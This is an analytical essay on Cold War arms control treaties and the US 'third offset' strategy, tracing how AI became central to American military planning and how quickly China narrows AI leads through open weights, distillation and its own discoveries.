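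The United States took four decades to reverse its decision to put multiple warheads on its land-based missiles. In 2010 it announced that every Minuteman III would go back to a single warhead. The Pentagon said this would reduce "the incentives for either side to strike first", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV*.

### The INF Treaty

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO had nothing similar on land. In 1979 it decided to deploy American missiles in response while offering talks. In 1981 Ronald Reagan proposed that neither side have such missiles, which would have required Moscow to scrap hundreds of them in return for an American promise not to deploy its own. The Soviet Union refused, and it walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the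 first American missiles arrived.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In return for the larger cut, Mikhail Gorbachev got the American Pershing II removed, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes. He also wanted better relations and lower military spending.

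In the 1987 INF Treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted far more intrusive on-site inspections than any earlier Soviet leader had. Inspectors watched the missiles being cut up or blown up, visited former bases at short notice, and for 13 years kept a permanent watch outside one missile factory in each country. A complete ban made their job easier, since a single forbidden missile was proof of a violation. The treaty did not cover missiles on ships and aircraft, where the United States had the stronger position.

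### Precision weapons and the CFE Treaty

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in November 1990, dealt with the Soviet advantage that both American offsets had tried to counter. NATO and the Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 6,800 combat aircraft between the Atlantic and the Urals. The treaty also capped other armoured vehicles and attack helicopters. The Pact had to give up far more than NATO. Governments exchanged detailed lists of their equipment, which inspectors checked, and destroyed or converted more than 50,000 weapons.

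These limits did not cover the sensors, command networks and guided munitions that gave NATO its advantage. NATO could replace an aircraft that dropped unguided bombs with one that dropped guided bombs without changing its aircraft count. Because accurate bombs let each aircraft destroy far more targets, an equal ceiling on aircraft favoured the side with better bombs and better information about targets.

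Inspectors would have struggled to verify limits on guided weapons. They can count tanks in a depot, but a guided bomb may be an ordinary bomb with a kit attached, and its usefulness depends on satellites and software they cannot see. NATO also did not want to offer limits. It refused Moscow's request to include naval forces, where the West was stronger.

Soviet reformers had political reasons to accept a lopsided bargain. Gelman found that they expected large cuts to weaken Western support for military spending. By December 1989 he already saw a strong tendency within NATO to reduce forces without waiting for a treaty.

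### Do limits come only at parity?

The claim does not hold as a general rule, because in most of the agreements below one side was clearly ahead in the weapon or activity under discussion.

| Agreement | Who was ahead | What the leader kept or got in return |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | United States | Underground testing, where it also led |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | United States, in technology | A halt to new Soviet ICBM silos |
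| SALT I, 1972 | Soviet Union, in launchers | Its lead in launchers |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet Union | Removal of the Pershing II |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | Soviet Union and its allies | Lower costs and better relations with the West |

A weaker version of the claim is still defensible. It is hard to find a government that gave up an advantage it valued, could afford and expected to keep without getting something comparable in return. That version also explains why the United States protected MIRVs in 1969 and guided weapons in 1990.

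In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union announced unilateral cuts to their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty. On 27 September George H. W. Bush said the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from overseas and destroy them, and would remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service in a few years, far faster than negotiators could have arranged.

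The United States was then the strongest country in the world, but these weapons had lost most of their value to it. The Warsaw Pact was gone, the Gulf War had shown what conventional weapons could do, and a failed coup in Moscow that August had made Bush worry about who controlled Soviet warheads. Because the two sides moved so quickly, neither could inspect the other, and American officials later complained that Russia had not carried out all its promises.

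### Is restraint returned?

Critics of arms control doubt that rivals reciprocate restraint. Keith Payne, writing with Trachtenberg and others, points out that supporters of the ABM Treaty expected it to remove the Soviet motive for building more missiles, but the largest growth in Soviet offensive power came afterwards. He cites General Nikolai Detinov, a participant in Soviet arms control policy, who said the treaty freed resources for the next generation of MIRVed ICBMs.

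The Soviet missile programme is good evidence against the optimists of 1972, but Gerard Smith had predicted such a programme if MIRVs stayed legal. The United States was deploying MIRVs when it signed, so the programme does not show how Moscow would have responded to American restraint on MIRVs. The evidence suggests that a limit on one weapon can move money to another.

Biological weapons are a better example for the critics. Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the United States and the Soviet Union joined a ban in 1972 that had no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. The response to Bush's announcement in 1991 supports the case for restraint, although Soviet leaders had their own reasons to gather up scattered warheads. On this record, restraint works best when the rival wants much the same thing anyway,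 and trusting the rival without inspections is dangerous when secret cheating would bring a large advantage.

In 1985 Schelling wrote that arms control had "gone off the tracks" because negotiators argued over the number of weapons and neglected their character. He cared more about accuracy, speed, readiness and the number of warheads per target, since these determine whether a side could gain by striking first. MIRVs were an obvious example, because one missile could carry warheads for several targets.

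Cameron thinks Schelling's standard was too narrow. In his view, the superpowers used treaties mainly to contain political dangers, such as the spread of nuclear weapons and the dispute over Germany. American presidents kept improving their weapons partly to reassure allies who might otherwise have built nuclear weapons of their own. This explains why the United States held on to its technology, but it does not refute Schelling, because a policy that reassured West Germany could still make the Soviet Union more afraid of a first strike.

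### The end of the treaties

The ABM Treaty was the first to end. George W. Bush withdrew from it in June 2002 to build defences against countries such as North Korea, and the next day Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned MIRVs on land-based missiles. Trachtenberg and colleagues stress that Russia also signed the Moscow Treaty that year, which included large cuts in deployed warheads. The withdrawal therefore did not stop reductions, but it ended the best chance of removing the MIRVs that Smith had tried to ban.

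Russia later named missile defence and long-range conventional weapons as obstacles to further nuclear cuts, as it did after Barack Obama proposed in 2013 to reduce deployed warheads by a third. China has also complained about both. Their concern becomes more reasonable as arsenals shrink. If an enemy's conventional strikes and interceptors could together destroy 100 warheads, a country with 1,550 would lose about 6 per cent of its force, but a country with 300 would lose a third. American officials reply that their 44 long-range interceptors could not stop a Russian attack. That is true, but Russia and China are planning for what the United States might build over decades. They also have an interest in limiting weapons in which the United States leads.

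The United States left the INF Treaty in August 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. American officials also wanted to leave because the treaty covered conventional as well as nuclear missiles but did not bind China, which had built hundreds of missiles in the banned range. Russia suspended its participation in the CFE Treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

New START, signed in 2010, was the last remaining treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Vladimir Putin suspended Russian participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep its limits for another year if Washington did the same. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее»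 стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the United States wanted a better agreement that included China.

*(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported informal understanding that neither the United States nor Russia would do anything drastic for six months. That period ended without a new agreement. In July, Russian state media reported that the Russian envoy Gennady Gatilov said Washington had confirmed it was ready to put stored warheads back on its missiles (Mamrov, 2026, *Гатилов*). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Three weeks later Donald Trump said he was already discussing cuts with Russia and China.

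Trump said that China could reach the American level in five years, according to Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026). To grow from about 620 warheads to the 3,700 in the American stockpile in that time, China would have to add more than 600 a year, about six times its fastest recent pace.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) reports that they declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date and did not commit to reducing weapons. China has long answered American requests for talks by pointing to its smaller arsenal. The United States and Russia each have more than 5,000 warheads, including retired ones, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).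 A freeze would make China's inferiority permanent, much as the American proposal of 1964 would have made the Soviet Union's.

But New START expired even though the United States and Russia were close to parity. A third large arsenal makes limits harder to agree on. In 2023 a bipartisan commission told Congress that American forces must be able to deter Russia and China at the same time. If this comes to mean matching their combined arsenals, no set of ceilings can satisfy all three countries. If Russia and China were each allowed 1,550 warheads, the United States would want 3,100, twice as many as either of the others.

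## How AI became the basis of a third offset

When Robert Work returned to the Pentagon in May 2014, he already had a partial answer to the shrinking American lead in precision weapons. That January, he and Shawn Brimley, a colleague at the Center for a New American Security, had published a report on preparing for war in the "robotic age". According to the RAND history by Gentile and colleagues, Work and Brimley warned that other countries might be ready for such a war before the much bigger and slower American defence bureaucracy was.

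### The launch

On 15 November 2014 Chuck Hagel, the defence secretary, signed a memo creating the Defense Innovation Initiative, as the third offset was first officially called. In a speech the same day, he did not say which technology would provide the next advantage.

This vagueness lasted. Gentile and colleagues found that the initiative's leaders sometimes named AI and autonomous vehicles and sometimes claimed not to mind which technology they used. Hasik (2018), in *Beyond the Third Offset*, noticed the same inconsistency in Work's speeches. In Brussels in April 2016, Work talked almost entirely about AI and autonomy, but that September he complained that it drove him "crazy" when people equated the third offset with the two.

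Work set up two committees to push his ideas through the Pentagon. The Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel brought together 15 to 20 senior officers and officials every three months. The Breakfast Club, a group of colonels and civilians of similar rank, met twice a month to prepare the panel's work. Work also revived the long-range research planning programme of the 1970s and paid for more wargames, hoping that officers who played them would see for themselves why they needed new weapons.

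Two other offices worked on the technology. Ashton Carter had created the Strategic Capabilities Office in 2012 to find new uses for existing weapons. Its best-known success was adapting the SM-6, an anti-aircraft missile, to sink ships as well. As defence secretary in 2015, Carter launched the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx) in Silicon Valley, which aimed to give technology firms contracts within about 60 days. One of its projects gave Navy SEALs a pair of small drones for raids on buildings. The first drone blew open a door, and the second flew in, mapped the room and located the people inside.

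This was useful, but hardly comparable to stealth aircraft. Raj Shah, who ran DIUx from 2016, told the RAND team that the individual products did not much matter. He wanted to prove that the Pentagon could buy quickly from unfamiliar companies.

### What Work meant by human-machine teaming

In a November 2015 speech, Robert Work described computers that help people decide, such as the F-35 fighter's helmet, which shows the pilot a single picture assembled from many sensors. He also described crewed vehicles working with uncrewed ones, such as a Navy patrol aircraft that shares a search with a large drone. He expected machines to act alone mainly where people are too slow, for example in responding to a cyber attack, and did not expect robots to replace soldiers.

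He thought faster decisions would make the whole network of sensors and weapons more effective, because targets move. Suppose a missile needs ten minutes to reach a truck driving at 30 kilometres an hour. If software cuts the time it takes to order the strike from 20 minutes to two, the total delay falls from 30 minutes to 12, and the area where the truck could be shrinks from 707 square kilometres to 113.

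Work liked to cite a 2005 chess tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers. Two amateurs with three ordinary PCs beat grandmasters who also had computers, and won the tournament, because they were better at using their machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that human help adds little. A person improves a machine's decisions only while the person can still spot its mistakes. People may be able to do this for longer in war, which is much less orderly than chess, but Work's example does not show that their advantage will last.

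### Changed minds and small budgets

Many officers thought the third offset sounded like the grand modernization schemes of the 1990s. Work's aide Ylli Bajraktari estimated that at first a third of the Breakfast Club believed in it, a third came because they had orders to, and the rest were curious sceptics. The armed services also feared that paying for new technology would force them to cut brigades, squadrons and ships. Jim McCarthy, who worked on the Navy's budget, said the Navy accepted Work's reasoning but had a fleet to maintain, and could not change much unless it gave up some of its missions.

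Work left office in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the panel only once, and it last met in mid-2018. By then Jim Mattis, Donald Trump's first defence secretary, had dropped the third offset label but kept many of the ideas. His National Defense Strategy of January 2018 made "inter-state strategic competition, not terrorism" the Pentagon's main concern, named China and Russia as the competitors, and listed AI and autonomy among the most important technologies. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategist at the time, told the RAND team that the Pentagon could not have had that strategy without the third offset.

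Gentile and colleagues conclude that the initiative changed how the Pentagon thought about China, Russia and private industry, but that in the short time it lasted it did not produce forces that offset Chinese or Russian strengths. The second finding is better supported than the first. Their evidence for Work's influence comes largely from interviews with people who worked with him, and they concede that nobody can show a direct link between his efforts and the 2018 strategy. Russia's annexation of Crimea and China's island-building in the South China Sea would probably have changed many minds anyway.

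A simpler objection is that the third offset barely changed the Pentagon's budget. The Strategic Capabilities Office's budget grew from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016, which is still tiny by Pentagon standards. For 2017, the Pentagon requested about $3.6 billion for all third-offset technologies, or 0.6 per cent of its $583 billion request. Malcolm Currie's plan for the second offset, by contrast, would have taken about 40 per cent of the Pentagon's research budget.

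Work's defenders can argue that he chose to start small. He had learned from William Perry that the services would not abandon their existing programmes when told to, and Shah was sure the Pentagon would have rejected a multibillion-dollar proposal. The second offset also got most of its money from a later administration, but whether this defence holds depends on what Work's successors bought.

### Maven and Replicator

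Work's most lasting project was the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team, better known as Project Maven, which he set up in April 2017. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Maven's software searched the video for objects of interest and flagged them for the analysts. The project later grew into a general system for finding targets, and American forces used it in the 2026 war with Iran.

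Of all the American AI programmes, Replicator comes closest to the original meaning of an offset, because it was designed to counter a specific rival's strength. Kathleen Hicks, deputy defence secretary under Joe Biden, announced it in August 2023. She wanted to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones and boats within 18 to 24 months to overcome China's advantage in mass, meaning its larger numbers of ships, missiles and people.

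Replicator missed its target of delivering thousands of drones by August 2025, and the military had reportedly received only hundreds by then. Defense One (2026) blames the lack of a permanent home and steady funding, among other things, and DroneXL (2026) mentions repeated test failures that the Wall Street Journal uncovered. In late 2025 the Pentagon dissolved Replicator and gave its work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) within Special Operations Command.

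Replicator's failure suggests that the Pentagon had trouble buying even simple autonomous weapons quickly, which is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on technology that changes every few months. The failure is weak evidence about whether masses of cheap drones could offset China's advantage in numbers, since Ukraine was making drones by the million in the same years.

### Offset or dominance?

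In a memo of 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, Trump's current defence secretary, set out a new AI strategy for the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War (2026). He called for "Military AI Dominance" and an "AI-first" force, and ordered seven projects. One was to develop ways to use and counter swarms and other AI weapons, and another was to give AI models to all three million military and civilian staff. New commercial models were to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. Hegseth accepted that this would be risky but wrote that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of models not reliably doing what their users intend.

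Hegseth wanted to build on America's "core asymmetric advantages", among them computing power, private capital and data from two decades of military operations, much as Andrew Marshall had wanted to compete where the United States was strongest. But an offset strategy starts from a rival's strength, and Hegseth identified none in his unclassified memo, where he did not even name China or Russia. Building on an existing American lead is closer to what Perry called "force dominance" in the 1990s.

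The *National Defense Strategy*, published two weeks later, is more modestly worded. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Defense Strategy Downplays Threat of Confrontation With China* (2026), it directs the Pentagon to maintain a "favorable balance of military power" in the region around China, and disclaims any aim of "dominating, humiliating, or strangling China". In his covering letter to the *2026 National Defense Strategy* (2026), Hegseth promises "peace through strength" and asks allies to carry more of the burden. Larger allied forces can also make up for a rival's numbers, but relying on them reverses the reasoning of 1953, when Eisenhower turned to nuclear weapons partly because the allies would not supply enough divisions.

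The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, combines the two approaches. It sets priorities for "battlefield dominance", but it also proposes to shape technological competition "toward areas of U.S. strength", which is in line with Marshall's thinking. The White House wants "clear technological superiority" under the sea and in space, but only a "competitive advantage" in AI and autonomy.

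The change since 2014 is smaller than this wording suggests, since Hagel's memo also referred to sustaining American "military superiority". The bigger difference is that Work began with specific operational problems, such as Chinese missiles that could keep American forces away from Taiwan, and asked what could solve them. Hegseth began with the technology and told every part of the military to find uses for it. His approach may spread AI faster, but it gives planners no obvious way to tell whether AI has offset any military disadvantage.

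### The money for autonomy

For the 2027 budget, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, about 240 times the $225.9 million it received in 2026 and far more than Work ever had. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that this was part of a $75 billion request for drones and defences against them.

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the requested money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. A Pentagon official also told Task & Purpose that the request "consolidates and expands" work on uncrewed systems, so some of the apparent growth may come from moving existing programmes under one heading.

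By late November 2026 the reconciliation money looked unlikely. Beinart (2026) reports in *Coons* that the senior Democrat on the Senate's defence spending panel thought Congress was "out of time" to pass a reconciliation bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* moved nearly $69 billion of one-time requests into regular funding and listed drones among its priorities. That is about a fifth of the $350 billion the Pentagon had wanted through reconciliation. A proportional share would give DAWG about $11.6 billion, far below the request but still about 50 times its 2026 budget.

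Even a fifth of the request would give the third offset, for the first time, funding in proportion to its ambitions. But a large one-time sum is a poor way to build forces. The committee argued in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady funding increases, and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not achieve it. Replicator had already struggled without consistent funding.

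### Suppliers who can refuse

The government paid for most of the technology behind the earlier offsets and largely decided who could have it. A company that built stealth aircraft had essentially one customer, but the best AI comes from firms that sell mainly to businesses and the public. The White House now concedes that the private sector has critical capabilities "that the government does not possess".

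Matt Turpin, an adviser to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs during the third offset, illustrated the change to the RAND team with the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear. In the 1980s, he said, the government had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because Soviet engineers might learn from its electronics. By the mid-2010s such a ban would have been pointless because Chinese firms were supplying the parts.

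Commercial suppliers can also refuse to cooperate. Google worked on Project Maven until 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against taking part in "the business of war" and the company decided not to renew its contract. One company's refusal does little harm when its rivals can do the same job, and Maven survived because other firms took over the work.

The dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, was harder to resolve. In his January memo Hegseth ordered officials to put a clause allowing "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Anthropic would not lift its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

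In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September or risk losing all their Pentagon business, according to the news report *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). Within a month the contractors learned they could ignore the order for now. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American military networks, was still using Anthropic's Mythos model. Senior agency officials argued that finding and fixing weaknesses in the Pentagon's systems would be far harder without Mythos.

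Hegseth argues that elected governments should decide how the military uses its tools within the law, and that a force cannot rely on a weapon whose maker can object in the middle of a war. Anthropic argues that today's models are not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human control, and that the law has not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible. An outsider can accept both worries. The dispute also showed how much each side needed the other's cooperation. The Pentagon could threaten Anthropic's business with every military contractor, but it could not easily replace the company's best model.

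The nuclear offset also depended on allies, because American bombers needed their bases. But Washington could negotiate with a handful of governments that feared the same enemy. An AI company also has to consider its employees, its investors and customers around the world, and it can replace the model the military relies on at any time.

### The case for an AI offset

The fullest recent argument for an AI offset comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google head Eric Schmidt founded in 2021. Bajraktari runs it, and Work is on its board of advisers. The project proposed a strategy called Offset-X in 2022, and *Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff and colleagues, 2025) updated it.

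Some proponents of a third offset reject both keeping a military lead over every adversary, which would cost too much for too long, and pulling back, which would ignore threats that cross borders. They think an offset would be cheaper because the United States could concentrate on sensors, AI and autonomy. Sensors would find the enemy, AI would sort the information and suggest what to do, and large numbers of cheap machines would carry out the attack. They argue that no human staff could direct a million drones, so the side with better software would decide and act faster.

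Work's influence is obvious here, but Lyons and colleagues also have evidence from Ukraine that he did not have in 2014. Drones there have made it very hard to gather tanks or troops without being seen. Schmidt has a financial interest in the argument because he backs a company that makes military drones, but that does not weaken the evidence from Ukraine.

The paper acknowledges that many new technologies no longer provide a lasting advantage, and argues that whoever adapts fastest will win. This would be a different kind of offset from stealth, which gave the United States a lead because the Soviet Union could not build it. An advantage in adaptation has to be won again every few months. Yet the paper also describes American defence institutions as slow to adapt and stuck in long buying cycles. It is proposing to base the strategy on something the Pentagon does badly, and its recommendations,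 such as an innovation fund of at least 1 per cent of the defence budget, are mostly attempts to fix that.

### Who would be offsetting whom?

Hasik doubted that AI would make up for China and Russia's actual advantages, which were numbers and distance. Drones can add numbers, but they still have to travel to Eastern Europe or the western Pacific unless they are permanently stationed there. Better software can help a ship's crew respond to a missile attack, but the ship will run out of interceptors just as soon. He thought the United States might do better with technologies it already led in, such as stealth, or with lasers and rail guns, which could shoot down missiles cheaply.

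Hasik's alternatives have a mixed record. The Navy halted its rail-gun programme in 2021, while AI has improved faster than almost anyone expected in 2018. He also acknowledges that the second offset took a risk on immature technology and succeeded.

His argument about comparative advantage has held up better. The United States had long been strong in software, but China could buy or study much of the same commercial technology. A leader can even hurt itself by making older weapons obsolete. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, the ship outclassed every other battleship afloat, including Britain's own. Britain's fleet was much larger than Germany's, so making the older ships obsolete gave Germany some hope of catching up.

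AI might help China offset American strengths. American forces must cross an ocean and then depend on a few ports, airfields, supply depots and aircraft carriers. Cheap autonomous weapons that can find and attack concentrated targets would threaten all of these.

But Chinese troops would also have to cross the sea to invade Taiwan, and their landing ships would be just as concentrated. Swarms of drones already on the island could attack them without waiting for American reinforcements. If these weapons favour the side that does not have to move, they may help Taiwan resist an invasion while making it harder for the United States to send help. An AI offset would then depend less on having better models than on getting enough drones to Taiwan before a war starts.

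## How long an AI lead lasts and how China is responding

An AI offset can work only if the United States keeps its lead in AI long enough to use it. American forces had precision weapons for about two decades before China could field something comparable. By most current measures, the US lead in AI models is less than a year.

Researchers usually measure the American lead in AI by comparing closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The strongest closed models are American and the strongest open-weight ones are Chinese, so the gap between them roughly shows how far China is behind.

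*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the date of each major open-weight model with the first day a public closed model reached the same score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months before (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

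| Technology | Leader | Follower | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | US test, July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years |
| Hydrogen bomb | US test, November 1952 | Soviet two-stage test, November 1955 | 3 years |
| Precision strike | Gulf War, 1991 | Chinese anti-ship ballistic missile in service, around 2010 | 19 years |
| AI models, general ability | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, measured in December 2026 | 3 months |
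| AI models, cybersecurity | Closed models of March and April 2026 | GLM-5.3, measured in October 2026 | 6–7 months |

How long the United States led in hydrogen bombs depends on which Soviet test one counts. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, the Soviet Union exploded a simpler bomb that got part of its energy from fusion.

The AI figures are also less exact than they look. Raschka's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterward because no better open-weight model appeared. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Nobody outside the companies knows how far ahead their unreleased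 models are.

Published tests probably make the gap look too small. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions or train on them by accident. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones. Armies also need models to handle unfamiliar problems, so a Chinese lag of eight months may be more realistic than one of three.

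### A better model and a stronger force

The atomic bomb shows that a country's lead in forces can last long after its lead in knowledge ends. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but in 1950 it had only about five bombs, while the United States had about 300. Soviet intercontinental missiles did not outnumber American ones until around 1970.

Having the best AI model is likewise only a start. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, argues that American military strength now rests on the lead of a few AI companies, but concedes that the armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy the models. To build a system that finds targets, engineers have to connect the model to satellites and radars, collect labelled pictures of enemy vehicles, and make sure the links work under jamming. Crews have to learn when not to trust the system, and their commanders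 may have to change how they plan.

These steps can easily outweigh the gap between models, since

lead in forces = gap between models + rival's time to field − own time to field

Suppose China's AI models trail American ones by three months. If the United States takes 24 months to turn a model into a working military system and China takes 18, China fields its system three months earlier. If the United States takes 12 months and China takes 24, the American lead is 15 months.

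Pete Hegseth's order to give American forces new commercial models within 30 days of release could shorten the time they take to adopt AI, but mainly for office work. Putting a new model into a ship's missile defences takes longer than putting it on an office network because engineers have to test the whole system again.

For many weapons, the follower also needs only a model that is good enough. If software on American drones recognizes a tank 98 per cent of the time, 1,000 drones will recognize 980 tanks. China would need 1,032 drones with a 95 per cent success rate to match that, and a country with large factories can easily make the extra 32. In cyber operations, a small difference may matter much more, because one side's software has to beat the other's directly.

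AI is also progressing so fast that models can go from failing at a task to succeeding within a few months. Mantell and Stewart describe how, in six months, the best models went from struggling with a difficult video game to winning more than 90 per cent of runs at its basic level. A rival six months behind may therefore lack an ability altogether, but only for a short time.

### Copying through distillation and open weights

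Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed on the American plutonium bomb design, and Soviet scientists copied it closely. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved them one or two years. The Soviets still had to obtain uranium and build reactors, which took up much of the remaining time.

AI developers can copy from one another without stealing anything from inside a laboratory. In distillation, a developer sends a very large number of questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and records its answers. The developer then trains a second model, the student, to give similar answers. Answers that include step-by-step reasoning are especially useful because the student can learn the method as well as the solution. The developer avoids much of the costly trial and error that went into building the teacher.

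Distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but American companies forbid customers to use it to build competing models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, of doing so on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory describes resellers, known as "transfer stations", that hide where queries to the American models come from (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development.

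Their account calls for some caution because it names GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but GPT-5 became public only in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, also criticizes Chinese distillation but describes its role as "not decisive" (Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*). His judgement is more plausible, because a model that only imitates another cannot surpass it, and Chinese companies still need good engineers and a great deal of computing power. Still, distillation helps explain why they are months behind instead of years.

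Reuters reported on MyJoyOnline in July 2026 that distillation was also widespread in Chinese defence research, and that the researchers wanted specialized models they could run without huge data centres. In one paper that Cheung describes, members of a military unit distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarized computer code almost as well as GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 was already old, and publication in China can take a year or two, so such papers show the least that Chinese researchers can do now.

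A military does not have to distil a model whose weights are public, because it can download the model and adapt it. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's Academy of Military Science had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for intelligence work. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so an American company that stops publishing its weights denies the Chinese military very little. When Chinese companies publish their weights, they also give up part of China's lead over other countries, including any lead over the United States in a particular skill.

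Even a model that trails the leaders can be dangerous. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in a controlled test GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It inferred the flaws from fixes that had not yet reached users. A country with a better model could have found those flaws months earlier, but it benefits only if it installs the fixes in time.

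### Independent discovery

A leader can keep all its secrets and still lose its lead if a rival makes the same discovery independently. Soviet physicists worked out the two-stage design of the hydrogen bomb in 1954, apparently without the kind of help from spies they had received on the atomic bomb.

On 5 December 2026, two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both companies were testing unreleased models at the time. The discovery has obvious value to intelligence agencies. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed, so anyone with enough ability could have found them.

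The companies told the US government promptly and did not publicly name any algorithms. They say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which use different mathematics. But they warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

If five other laboratories each have an independent 20 per cent chance of finding the same weaknesses within a year, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The probability would be lower if the laboratories use similar methods and so tend to succeed or fail together. It would be higher if the announcement encourages them to look, much as Hiroshima showed every government that an atomic bomb was possible.

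Discoveries by two companies near the front of the field do not show how soon a laboratory further behind would find the weaknesses. The companies are withholding the exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether days or months separated their discoveries. If a Chinese laboratory were six or seven months behind, as Chinese laboratories are in cybersecurity generally, it could find the weaknesses by the middle of 2027 or somewhat sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the newer standards in the first half of 2027, but many other organizations will take longer.

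A country could lose an offensive advantage of this kind without knowing it. Using the lead for defense is safer, because computers that have switched to sound cryptography stay protected when a rival finds the weakness in the old cryptography.

### Chips, data and skilled organizations

Chips are the nearest AI equivalent to plutonium. Anyone can copy a model's file in minutes, but running a million copies takes an enormous number of chips. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China.

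Since 2022 the US government has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Huawei, China's main producer, cannot make enough to replace them. Huawei's chips perform less well, and it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI processor. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give it about 99 times Huawei's computing output. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would match Nvidia's memory but still produce only a ninth as much computing.

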